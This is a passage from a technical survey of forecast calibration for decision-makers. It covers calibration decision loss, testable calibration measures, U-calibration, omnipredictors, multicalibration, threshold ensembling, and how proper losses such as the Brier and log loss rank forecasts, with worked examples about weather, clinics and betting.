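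The gap between the users' actual loss and the loss the reports implied shrank within about five rounds, and ended up smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, an existing method that fits a correction with adjustable parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points. The users' average loss fell only slightly, so the benefit was mostly that they could predict their losses better. In a more realistic case, a hospital chose whether to treat, and missing a malignant lesion carried a high loss. Before the correction, the hospital's actual loss was generally much higher than the reports implied. Afterward, the two nearly matched.

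On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the method used 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, it still reduced the gap, but by less, and it needed more rounds and was more likely to overfit. Dirichlet calibration did far worse at that size. The method raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points. The random costs treat every class alike, unlike a clinic's, so neither test shows how much a real user would gain.

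*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) tests what the two promises leave out by training a second model to predict the first model's squared error on each case. If the first model gives a yes-or-no outcome probability p, its implied estimate of that error is p(1 − p). Across several kinds of model, the more the second model improved on this estimate, the larger the first model's calibration error tended to be in its worst subgroup. A clinic whose patients come mostly from one subgroup could therefore misjudge its losses even if the estimate is right for the whole population.

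People may also not respond to probabilities as the theory assumes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), calibrating a model's probabilities did not by itself bring participants' decisions closer to its predictions. Decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely when the researchers also adjusted the probabilities for how people tend to distort them, as described by prospect theory. The study covered two kinds of task, and participants' choices had no real consequences.

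### Calibration decision loss

Developers can't achieve perfect calibration, so they need to know how much the remaining errors could harm users' decisions. The standard measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between each report and the event's frequency among cases with that report. In Hu and Wu's rain example, every report is off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2, but the person with the umbrella loses nothing by trusting the forecasts.

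Hu and Wu measure the harm to users. A user's swap regret is the loss the user could have avoided by using the best fixed response to each report. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest swap regret among best-responding users whose losses lie between 0 and 1.

In the rain example, the worst-off users are able to abstain. One such user guesses whether it will rain, losing 1 for a wrong guess and 0.39 for declining to guess. Both forecasts imply a 40% chance of guessing wrong, so this user always declines. But a guess would be wrong only 20% of the time, so the user loses 0.19 more than necessary. As the loss for declining approaches 0.40, the regret approaches 0.20, and no user's regret can be higher than that. The CDL is therefore 0.2, the same as the ECE.

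The ECE and the CDL can also be very different. Suppose a model issues 100 evenly spaced reports equally often, all one percentage point too high. The ECE is 0.01. But a user with a single threshold is affected only by the few reports next to that threshold, and the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is always at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE.

The CDL is also stricter than Kleinberg and colleagues' U-calibration, which compares each user only with the best fixed action. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the forecast is 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. No user would do better by ignoring these forecasts, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 20% carries it every day, and the CDL counts as regret the loss from carrying it after forecasts of 25%, when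 it never rains.

Decision calibration for one known user does not guarantee a low CDL either. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose reported risk is above 25%. It leaves two equal groups untreated because their reported risks are 10% and 20%, but their actual risks are 30% and 0%. Reported and actual risks both average 15%, so treating everyone would be worse than treating no one. But the clinic could do better by treating only the group with a reported risk of 10%, since its actual risk is 30%.

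### Measures that can be tested on data

If a model issues only a few different reports, a developer with enough cases of each can estimate the CDL. Most models almost never issue exactly the same report twice, and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the estimate then fails. Its example is a perfectly calibrated model whose reports are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In a sample of any size, each report appears once and its outcome is either 0 or 1, so a user with hindsight could have chosen the right response to every report. For a user with the Brier loss, the sample therefore shows a regret of at least 1/9, although the true regret is zero.

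Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this problem affects every measure that is never lower than the swap regret of a best-responding user. No such measure shrinks to zero on ever larger samples from every calibrated model. The ECE has the same problem. Developers usually estimate it by grouping similar reports into bins, but Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, cite a proof that for any choice of bins, the estimate is off by at least 0.49 for some model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

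The distance between a model's reports and those of the nearest calibrated model is much easier to estimate, but users can still make bad decisions when it is small. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give an example like this one in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* An event happens in 75% of cases, and the model reports 74.9% whenever it is going to happen and 75.1% whenever it is not. These reports are only 0.1 percentage points from those of a calibrated model that always reports 75%, but a user with a threshold of 75% who trusts the first model gets every decision wrong.

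#### Ruling out strange responses

Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error. For each range of reports, the share of cases in the range is multiplied by the gap between their average report and the event's frequency among them, and the error is the largest of these products. It can be estimated reliably from a sample. A user choosing between two actions might reinterpret the reports while keeping them in the same order, such as by reading 40% as 20% and 60% as 80%. Doing so can reduce their loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error, on the scale of the threshold loss.

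The guarantee does not cover reinterpretations that change the order, such as treating patients with a reported risk of 10% but not those with 20%. Rossellini and colleagues argue that this matters little because nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but a computer program might follow such a rule. Suppose reports run from 40.0% to 59.9% in steps of a tenth, and the event is 20 points more likely than reported if the last digit is even and 20 points less likely if it is odd. The errors in any range nearly cancel, so the cutoff error is only 0.001. A program with a threshold of 50% that learned to use the last digit would reduce its average loss by about 0.075 per decision.

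Bairaktari and colleagues object that the restriction also leaves out general overconfidence and underconfidence. But the cutoff error still includes the ordinary kinds, which a correction can fix without changing the order of the reports. In the rain example, the forecasts are underconfident and the cutoff error is 0.1.

Gopalan and colleagues work out which other restrictions on responses make the CDL testable. Allowing only responses that rise with the report is enough, as is allowing only those that cross each level a limited number of times. Requiring only smoothness is not enough, because a smooth curve can wiggle very slightly around a user's threshold and switch the decision back and forth between neighboring reports.

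These results also help in choosing a correction method. Isotonic regression corrects the reports with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every proper loss at once. Rossellini and colleagues prove an upper bound on its cutoff error for finite samples. They also show that Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, can leave a cutoff error that no amount of data removes.

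#### Rounding the reports first

Bairaktari and colleagues keep every possible reinterpretation but assume, in their soft-binned CDL, that users round each report to a grid before acting on it. The rounding is random but correct on average, so with a grid of tenths, a report of 22% becomes 20% four times out of five and 30% otherwise. Many cases then share each rounded report, which makes the regret measurable. The grid is finer when the calibration error is smaller.

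For a model with a soft-binned CDL of 0.01, the grid has steps of 1/128. A user who rounds this way and then chooses the best action has a swap regret of at most about 0.036, if the user's losses lie between 0 and 1. This guarantee does not cover users who act on the exact report, and a developer cannot make unknown users round. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) argues that its measure, rankECE, is also testable and useful for decisions, but the impossibility proof implies that it too must weaken one of these two requirements.

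Bairaktari and colleagues compared several measures on simulated data, using a logistic model and a user with a threshold of 35%. The soft-binned CDL, the cutoff error and the binned ECE all tracked the user's regret closely. The researchers then reversed the model, so that it reported 80% instead of 20%. The cutoff error no longer tracked regret at all, and the soft-binned CDL tracked it moderately well. The binned ECE, an older measure, still tracked it closely and so did better than the new soft-binned CDL on this test. The soft-binned CDL usually varied least between samples, partly because its values tended to be smaller.

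#### Keeping only the loss estimate

These measures are for yes-or-no outcomes. Hegazy and colleagues note that with many classes, even measuring decision calibration for users with two actions is computationally infeasible. Their alternative, utility calibration, drops the guarantee that users will make the best decisions but keeps a stricter version of the guarantee about losses. Among cases where a user's expected loss falls in any given range, the average actual loss must match the average expected loss. The predictions used by the clinic with the 50% threshold would fail this test, because they put the disease rate at 10% in one untreated group and 30% in the other, when it is 20% in both.

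When a clinic supplies its own loss function, the developer can check the model against it, even with many classes. If the model passes, the clinic can at least recognize when it should expect to do badly. The developer still cannot search every possible user for the one with the largest error.

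## Guaranteeing low regret for every loss at once

Decision calibration compares a user with someone who responds differently to the same reports, so a model can pass even if its reports are uninformative. The most ambitious proposals compare users' results with what they could have achieved using other models. For every loss a user might have, the published model must do nearly as well as the best available alternative for that loss, so the developer does not choose a loss.

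### U-calibration

The simplest alternative is a constant forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who reports a probability each day and then learns whether the event happened. There are no features, and the outcomes need not follow any pattern. Let β be the share of days on which the event turned out to happen. A user's regret is

total loss from acting on the daily reports − total loss from acting on β every day.

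The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose losses lie within a fixed range. If it grows more slowly than the number of days, every such user's average regret goes to zero, so none of them would have done noticeably better by acting on the base rate instead of the forecasts.

A good Brier score does not guarantee low regret for every loss. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always reports either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The average Brier loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. But a user who can pay 10 to avoid a loss of 100 would do better with the constant forecast, which leads them to take the precaution every day at a cost of 10. If they follow the forecaster, they pay 10 on half of the days and lose 100 on a tenth of them, an average of 15 a day. Users whose precaution costs between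 20% and 80% of the loss it prevents do better with the forecaster than with the constant forecast, and other users do worse.

Checking each threshold is almost enough to find the worst-off user. A user whose losses lie within a range of one puts a total weight of at most 2 on the threshold losses, so that user's regret is at most twice the largest threshold-loss regret of any user with two actions.

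A forecaster who follows a fixed recipe cannot keep the U-calibration error low on every sequence, because an opponent who knew the recipe could make the event happen exactly when the report was below 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore randomize the reports. Their algorithm, ForecastHedge, builds on Hedge, a standard method for repeated decisions that picks an action more often the better it would have done so far. Let f be the event's frequency before day t, and T the total number of days. Hedge would have a user with threshold θ do nothing on day t with probability

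S((t − 1)(θ − f)/√T), where S(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

ForecastHedge draws its report from the one distribution that makes the report fall at or below each θ with this probability. Every two-action user who trusts the report then behaves as if they were running Hedge on their own losses. For example, if T is 10,000 and it has rained on 30% of the first 1,000 days, a user with a 40% threshold does nothing with probability 88%. If the frequency is still 30% after 5,000 days, that probability is above 99.99%.

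The randomness increases some users' losses. Even if it never rains, ForecastHedge reports a 100% chance of rain with probability at least 12% on each of days 2 to 101. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that random noise raises the expected Brier loss by exactly the variance of the report. Its method adds noise that shrinks as past outcomes accumulate. This keeps the total increase very small and still gives low regret to every user with bounded losses.

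U-calibration still allows swap regret. Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that this matters when the outcome is the weather, but they see a case for full calibration when an opponent controls the outcome and cares how the user acts.

### Omnipredictors

A constant forecast is a weak standard for a model that has features to work with. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, replace it with a benchmark class C, a set of rules that each turn the features x into an action. The class might contain all small decision trees, for instance. A model p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if

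E[ℓ(a(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε

for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in C, where a(p(x)) is the user's best response to the report and ε is a small tolerance. The best rule can be different for each loss, but the model has to be the same for all of them.

If C contains only constant actions, this amounts to the U-calibration guarantee for cases drawn at random from a fixed population. U-calibration itself also holds for arbitrary sequences of outcomes. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) combine the two ideas in algorithms that compete with a benchmark class on arbitrary sequences. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) traces guarantees of this kind, for finite lists of losses, back to a 2009 analysis of a technique called defensive forecasting.

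An omnipredictor often cannot belong to the class it competes with. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, an event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are positive features. A user with a threshold of 50% should act when x₁ > x₂, and one with a threshold of 20% should act when 4x₁ > x₂. Both rules compare a weighted sum of the features with zero, but the weights differ, so no single weighted sum ranks the cases correctly for both users. Recalibrating a weighted sum does not help, because cases with the same score still share a score afterwards. An omnipredictor for the class containing just the two features serves both users almost as well as the true probabilities would.

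### Why multicalibration is enough

The first proof that a developer can train such models used an idea from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worried about a lender whose model gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community, but members who would almost certainly repay still cannot get a loan. The researchers proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, such as all the groups defined by a combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap, and a richer collection gives stronger protection.

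Gopalan and colleagues extend the definition to rules with numerical outputs. Among cases with the same report, the event must happen as often as the report implies, and the output of every rule in the collection must be uncorrelated with the outcome.

The example of a shop that orders umbrellas each morning shows why this is enough. The shop follows a rule in the benchmark class, and its loss is convex in the size of the order, so ordering the average of two amounts never gives a higher loss than alternating between them. On days when the model reports a 30% chance of rain, the shop sometimes orders 20 umbrellas and sometimes 60.

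1. Replace the orders on wet days with their average, and do the same for dry days. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the shop's average loss. (No real shop could do this, since it orders before knowing the weather, but the step can only flatter the rule.)
2. The orders are uncorrelated with rain, so the two averages are equal, say 40. The rule therefore does no better than an order of 40 on every one of these days.
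3. It rains on 30% of these days, so the best fixed order is the best response to the report. It costs no more than ordering 40.

The same argument works for every other report, so the shop does at least as well by responding to the model as by following the rule. The argument requires only that the shop's costs be convex, so one model can work for every convex loss.

If the orders had averaged 50 on wet days and 30 on dry ones, the rule would have contained information missing from the report. The covariance between order and rain would have been 0.3 × 0.7 × 20 = 4.2. A training algorithm can search for such rules, use them to split the cases that share a report, and repeat until no rule has an average covariance above a tolerance α. If changing the action by one unit changes the loss by at most B, users of the finished model lose at most 2αB more than they would with the best benchmark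 rule. Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee extends to weighted sums of the rules, with an error proportional to the total weight.

The guarantee does not extend to cut-offs applied to those sums. Suppose there are three independent yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 half of the time, and the event happens when an even number of them equal 1. No feature is correlated with the event, so no weighted sum is either, and a model that always reports 50% is multicalibrated for all weighted sums. Its users are wrong half the time, while predicting the event whenever the features sum to at least 2 is wrong only a quarter of the time. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover yes-or-no rules has to include those rules in the class.

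### Matching real and simulated losses

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version of the theorem that needs neither convex losses nor full multicalibration. Its logic resembles that of decision calibration. As before, the calculated loss is the average loss if outcomes were drawn from the reported probabilities. Then

actual loss with own response = calculated loss with own response ≤ calculated loss with benchmark rule = actual loss with benchmark rule.

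As with decision calibration, calibrated reports are enough for the first two steps. The benchmark rule c uses the features as well as the report, so its predicted and actual average losses match only if the model is also multiaccurate. Multiaccuracy means that the errors y − p(x) average to zero over all cases when weighted by ℓ(c(x), 1) − ℓ(c(x), 0), the amount by which the outcome changes the loss of someone who follows c.

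This argument can use a weaker condition than full calibration. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy is enough when combined with what they call proper calibration, which requires that, for every threshold, the reports at or below it are right on average. Proper calibration is close to the cutoff calibration that Rossellini and colleagues proposed for a different purpose.

### Training one model per threshold

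Gibbs and Tibshirani reach the guarantee more directly for yes-or-no outcomes. Proper losses are sums of threshold losses, so a model that nearly matches the benchmark class at every threshold also nearly matches it for every bounded proper loss. This reduces the unknown loss to one unknown number, the threshold θ.

A grid of m evenly spaced thresholds is enough in practice. If the reports are multiples of 1/m, and adding a constant to any member of the class gives another member, the thresholds between grid points add at most 1/m to the worst regret. For each threshold on the grid, the developer finds the member of the class with the lowest threshold loss and records only whether it puts each case above or below that threshold. The developer then combines these answers into a single report for each case.

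This is easy for the patients with risks of 5%, 30% and 60%. The benchmark class contains only models that output two values. The best one merges the upper two groups for a threshold of 20% and the lower two for a threshold of 50%.

| True risk | Best model for 20% | Best model for 50% | Combined report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 20% | below 50% | below 20% |
| 30% | above 20% | below 50% | between 20% and 50% |
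| 60% | above 20% | above 50% | above 50% |

The two models together place the middle group between the thresholds and one of the other groups on each side. A model that outputs only two values cannot put three groups in three different ranges. Both users now make the right decision for every patient, whereas either merger alone gave one of them a regret of 0.10 on a third of the patients.

Reports of 15%, 35% and 90% would satisfy the table, but a user with a threshold of 10% would then treat the lowest-risk group needlessly. Adding more thresholds to the grid prevents this. Multicalibration would also separate the groups if the training algorithm's tolerance were below 0.0625, which is the covariance between the rule "treat the upper two groups" and the disease among patients with a report of 17.5%.

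#### When the models conflict

Models for different thresholds can also contradict each other. In a simulation by Gibbs and Tibshirani, a single feature takes three values, and the class contains only straight lines in that feature.

| Feature | Share of cases | True probability | Best line for 35% | Best line for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 30% | below 35% | above 75% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 90% | above 35% | above 75% |
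| 0.85 | 30% | 40% | above 35% | below 75% |

A straight line cannot rise and then fall, so any line that puts the middle cases above 75% must also put the cases on one side of them above 75%. The user with a threshold of 75% loses less if those cases are the smaller group at 0.05.

No report for that group can be both below 35% and above 75%. The ensembling method of Gibbs and Tibshirani resolves the conflict by using how often the event happened in the training cases where the two lines disagree. That frequency is about 30%, so the report goes below 35%. The user with the 35% threshold does as well as with the best line for that threshold, and the user with the 75% threshold saves an average of 0.045 per case. The combined model puts all three groups in the right range.

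Sixteen thresholds allow 65,536 combinations of "above" and "below", far too many to check this way. The method instead merges the models for neighboring thresholds in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Each merger combines a model for a higher range of thresholds with one for a lower range. It starts with the higher-range reports and works down through the lower thresholds, checking whether the event is common enough among the conflicting cases to justify a high report. If it is not, the method switches those cases to the lower-range reports and checks the higher thresholds in the same way. A frequency below 30% is also below 40%, so one switch settles every lower-range threshold already checked, and the method never has to check a threshold twice.

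#### A game between weights and reports

The other way to combine the models is a repeated game that the algorithm plays against itself, with one round per training case. One player weights the thresholds, giving more weight to any threshold where the reports have done worse than the model trained for it. The other player chooses a report whose weighted loss will be no higher than that of the single-threshold models, whatever the outcome. Because the weights keep shifting toward the worst threshold, regret stays low at every threshold.

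Such a report always exists if the player can randomize. Threshold losses are proper, so a player who knew the true probability could report it and do at least as well in expectation as every single-threshold model. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a player who doesn't know the probability can do as well by drawing the report from a suitable distribution.

Suppose the model for the 20% threshold puts a case below 20% and the model for the 50% threshold puts the same case above 50%. If the two thresholds have equal weight, reporting 35% is better than following both models, whether or not the event occurs. If it occurs, the user with the 20% threshold saves 0.8 by acting and the user with the 50% threshold loses 0.5 by not acting. If it does not occur, the first user loses 0.2 and the second saves 0.5. The weighted saving is 0.15 in both cases. If the 20% threshold has four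 fifths of the weight, no single report does at least as well as following both models under both outcomes, but choosing between 35% and 10% by a coin toss does so on average.

The finished model also randomizes, so two identical patients can get different reports. To find the probabilities of the possible reports for a new patient, the developer has to solve a small optimization problem for every training case. Okoroafor and colleagues, who also use a game, asked whether a model without randomness could give an equally strong guarantee. The ensembling method produces such a model for proper losses.

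Gibbs and Tibshirani tested both methods on entries to a competition to forecast sales at Walmart stores. The benchmark class was 43 entrants' forecasts, converted into the probability that a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. The game and the ensembling method performed about equally well when there was enough data to combine the forecasts, and the game did better when there was very little data. A third method, designed for calibration and multiaccuracy, did worse than using the single best entrant's forecasts for everyone. The comparison used the best-performing setting for each method, which a developer would not know in advance.

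The ensembling method also works for a single named quantity, such as a mean or one quantile, but not for events with several possible outcomes, which have no comparable family of threshold losses. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) extends the game to that case, though the amount of data required grows steeply with the number of outcomes.

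### Any subgroup as well as any loss

Users may differ in the people they serve as well as in their losses. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical risk model. A doctor in intensive care needs a quick yes-or-no answer about one kind of patient, and an actuary needs precise probabilities for another. An omnipredictor's regret is low on average over all patients, but it can still be high for the doctor's patients.

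For every combination of a loss and a group, a panpredictor must do nearly as well as the best benchmark rule for that combination. The allowed shortfall is larger for smaller groups, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's share of all cases. The shortfall allowed for a group that makes up 1% of patients is therefore ten times that allowed for the whole population.

Balakrishnan and colleagues reduce the problem to a condition they call step calibration. It applies to every group, every benchmark rule with a numerical output, and every pair of cut-offs v and w. Among the group's members whose report is at most v and whose benchmark output is at most w, the reports must be right on average, again with a looser tolerance for small groups. The condition does not involve losses, but the developer must specify the groups before training, and the groups must be simple enough to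 learn from data.

### Decisions with a shared budget

Best responding means choosing an action for each case separately, which does not work when a hospital can treat only a limited number of patients. A hospital that can treat half of its patients, with equal numbers at 5%, 30% and 60% risk, should treat everyone at 60% and half of those at 30%. Another hospital with the same losses and budget, but with most of its patients at 60%, should treat nobody at 30%. A hospital therefore cannot choose the right action for a patient with a 30% risk without knowing the other patients' risks.

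*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) shows how users can solve the whole allocation problem at once. The user simulates a population in which every report is true, finds the best plan that satisfies the constraints there, and applies it to the real population. With a suitable model, the plan approximately satisfies the constraints in reality, and its loss is nearly as low as that of any benchmark rule that satisfies them.

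Constraints can also concern fairness. A hospital might require that patients who go on to have complications be equally likely to have received a treatment in two communities. It can't identify those patients in advance, so it has to estimate their numbers from the model's predictions. If the predictions are too high in one community and too low in the other, a plan that equalizes the estimated treatment rates will leave the actual rates unequal. Hu and colleagues therefore require calibration and multiaccuracy within each community, or multicalibration for some families of losses and constraints, and show by counterexample that conditions on the whole population are not enough. The developer must know which communities the constraints will involve, but doesn't need to know the specific constraints or losses.

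### The choice of benchmark class

One objection is that the guarantee is weak when the models in the benchmark class predict poorly. In the example with three yes-or-no features, the features completely determine the event, but a model that always reports 50% does at least as well as any weighted sum of them on every convex loss. That model is therefore an omnipredictor for the class, even though it gives users no information.

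The objection is correct, but removing the limit on the class would bring back the problem of learning the true probabilities.

An omnipredictor can also beat every rule in its class, though a developer cannot promise users that it will. The combined model in the straight-line example beats every line for the user with the 75% threshold. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with two yes-or-no features in which the best benchmark rule is wrong 25% of the time, while acting on any sufficiently multicalibrated model brings the error rate close to zero. The improvement comes from separating cases that a single rule would group together.

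A sensible choice is to include every model the developer might otherwise have published, much as the Walmart test included every eligible entrant. The guarantee then means that, whatever their losses, users would have gained almost nothing on average if the developer had published any of the other models instead. Adding more models strengthens the guarantee but requires more data.

Even when the class of benchmark rules is rich, a clinic with its own laboratory results may be able to do much better than the reports allow, because the benchmark rules use only the developer's features. An omnipredictor's guarantee also does not cover a clinic whose patients differ from the training population. A panpredictor's guarantee would cover that clinic if its patients were a typical sample of one of the groups that the developer specified in advance.

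## Whether one ordinary proper loss is already enough

Omnipredictors and decision-calibrated models take more work than a model trained on the Brier or logarithmic loss. The extra work is wasted if the ordinary model already serves nearly every user about as well. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they compare the model with different alternatives.

### A better score and a worse bet

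Kleinberg and colleagues argue against relying on a single loss. Their example is the forecaster described earlier, who always reports 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 events, half of which occur, this forecaster's total Brier loss is 200, while always reporting 50% gives a loss of 250.

In their version, the user with a 10% threshold bets on each event at 9-to-1 odds. A bet that the event will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If the user relies on the base rate, they bet that every event will happen, winning 450 and losing 50 for a total of 400. If they trust the forecaster, they bet against every event with a 0% forecast and bet that the rest will happen. The bets against win 40 and lose 90, and the other bets win 360 and lose 10, for a total of 300.

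Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any bounded proper loss: some forecaster matches the base rate on that loss while making some user lose a fixed amount per event. For the Brier loss, suppose the forecaster is always certain and is wrong 25% of the time, so that its total loss and the base rate's are both 250. Suppose also that a user loses 1 for a wrong guess and 0.01 for not guessing. Given the base rate, this user never guesses and loses 10 in total. If the user trusts the forecaster's reports instead, they always guess and lose 250.

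### What log loss changes

The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so it would penalize these overconfident forecasts infinitely, but a slightly more cautious forecaster avoids that penalty. If the reports are 5% and 95% and still favor the correct outcome 80% of the time, the total logarithmic loss is 640, compared with 693 for always reporting the base rate. The bettor still bets against the event after every report of 5%, and still earns only 300. The same is true for any low report between about 3.6% and 10%, paired with an equally confident high one.

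A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973 for the Brier loss explains why. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extends it to every proper loss:

loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the loss from always reporting the base rate. Resolution is how much a user could reduce that loss by replacing each report with the actual frequency of the event when that report is given. Miscalibration is the extra loss from taking the reports at face value. The bettor's loss is how far their earnings fall short of the 500 that a bettor with perfect foresight would earn. For the forecaster who reports 5% and 95%, these are the totals over 1,000 events:

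| Loss | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 250 | 90 | 22.5 | 182.5 |
| Logarithmic | 693 | 193 | 140 | 640 |
| Bettor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Both standard losses reward the forecaster for separating events that happen 20% of the time from events that happen 80% of the time. The right bet is the same in both cases, so the bettor gains nothing from this separation to offset the losses from miscalibration. If the forecaster reported 20% and 80%, the bettor would earn 400, the same as with the base rate.

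Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version of this. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user's regret relative to the base rate is at most four times the calibration error. Some real forecasters have little calibration error. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the average inflation and growth forecasts from a survey of American professional forecasters. These forecasts were much less accurate beyond the current quarter because they lost resolution.

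The counterexample is also consistent with the earlier bounds on regret, because they compare a user with someone who knows the true probabilities, not someone who relies on the base rate. Suppose the true probabilities are 20% and 80%. The forecaster who reports 0% and 100% has an excess Brier loss of 0.04 per event. The bettor has twice as much at stake as a user with the standard threshold loss, so the bound on the bettor's regret is 2·√0.04 = 0.4 per event, or 400 in total. The actual regret is 100. Painsky and Wornell's result that log loss controls many other losses is also about excess loss, so the example doesn't contradict it.

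A model with almost no excess Brier or logarithmic loss is therefore safe for every user whose losses are bounded, and a calibrated model is never worse than always predicting the base rate. But one model can have a lower Brier or logarithmic loss than another without being better for every user.

### When proper losses disagree about two models

Proper losses can disagree when one model is better at some thresholds and another is better at the rest, because they weight the thresholds differently. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions that together rule out such conflicts, for probabilities as well as for means and quantiles:

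- One forecaster has all the information that the other has.
- Both models are correctly specified, meaning that they can represent the truth given their information.
- Neither model has errors from estimating its parameters on limited data.

If any one of these fails, the ranking can depend on the loss, even with unlimited test data.

When a model is misspecified, the choice of loss also changes what it learns in training. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is x² plus noise, where x is normally distributed with a mean and variance of 1, but the model can only fit a straight line. Squared error leads to the line 2x. Two other losses are also consistent for the mean. One puts more weight on errors at low predictions and leads to 0.75 + x, while the other emphasizes high predictions and leads to −3 + 4x. When x is 3, the true mean is 9 and the three lines predict 6, 3.75 and 9. When x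 is 0, the true mean is 0 and they predict 0, 0.75 and −3. All three losses would lead to the true curve if the model could represent it.

Limited data can have a similar effect. Patton simulated a series that depends on its own last five values and fitted two models to 36 observations at a time, one using five past values and the other using two. The larger model had the right form but more parameters to estimate, while the smaller one left out useful information. The larger model did better under squared error, but the smaller one did better under losses sufficiently different from it.

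Real forecasts of American inflation showed the same kind of reversal. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff ranked first, a survey of professionals second, and a survey of consumers third. The order changed under losses that penalize errors in one direction more than the other. Patton concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should announce the exact loss in advance, which is impossible for a developer who doesn't know the users.

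#### How far calibration helps

Calibration removes some of these conflicts. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) gives the conditions under which one calibrated forecast of a mean, such as the probability of a yes-or-no event, is at least as good as another under every consistent loss. For an outcome y and a forecast X, these losses have the form φ(y) − φ(X) − φ′(X)·(y − X), with φ convex. The last term averages to zero when X is calibrated, so the expected loss is E[φ(y)] − E[φ(X)]. Forecast A is therefore at least as good as forecast B under every such loss exactly when E[φ(A)] is at least E[φ(B)] for every convex φ. A is then said to be larger in convex order, which roughly means that its values are more spread out.

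A constant forecast is the smallest in this order, so a calibrated forecast never does worse than always predicting the base rate. More spread is better only among calibrated forecasts, because adding random noise to a good forecast also spreads it out but makes it miscalibrated and worse.

A forecaster who has all of a rival's information and uses it correctly always produces a forecast at least as large in convex order. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves the matching result for quantiles and other quantities. But a forecaster can do at least as well as a rival under every loss without knowing everything the rival knows. Suppose the outcome is the sum of four independent parts with the same distribution and a mean of zero. A forecaster who knows two of the parts does at least as well under every loss as one who knows only one of the other two.

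The losses can rank two forecasters differently even when both are calibrated. In another of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees only a signal that raises or lowers the outcome by 1 with equal probability. The other sees only whether there is a crisis, which has a 5% chance of happening and lowers the outcome by 5. Both report the correct mean given what they know. Losses that emphasize low values favor the forecaster who sees crises, and losses that put enough emphasis on high values favor the one who sees the signal.

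*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) finds an exception for forecasts of compositions, such as parties' vote shares in an election. For one way of defining the average composition, all sufficiently smooth consistent losses rank any two forecasts identically. This exception does not hold when there are only two categories.

### What ordinary training achieves

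The betting example compares two forecasters but doesn't show what training would produce. A training algorithm that could soften the reports from 0% and 100% to 20% and 80% would reduce the Brier loss from 200 to 160, so it would not stop at the overconfident reports. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to groups in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They prove that minimizing squared loss over neural networks of a given size usually gives a model that is multicalibrated for every group a much smaller network can identify.

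1. Suppose a small network with k nodes gives each case a score c between −1 and 1, and the average of c·(y − p) is β. If β is not zero, the model's errors follow a pattern that the small network can detect.
2. Adding β·c to each report, and cutting off any result below 0 or above 1, reduces the squared loss by at least β².
3. The corrected model is itself a neural network, with only k + 2 more nodes than the original.
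4. The lowest attainable squared loss never rises as networks grow, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Adding k + 2 nodes can therefore reduce it by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α different sizes. At every other size, a model whose loss is within ε of the lowest has no pattern with β larger than √(α + ε).

If k is 98 and α is 0.0001, at most a million sizes are exceptions. Perfect training at any other size keeps β at or below 0.01. Adding a small penalty for size to the training objective avoids the exceptions. But β is an average over the whole population, so reports for a group that makes up a tenth of it could still be wrong by 10 percentage points on average.

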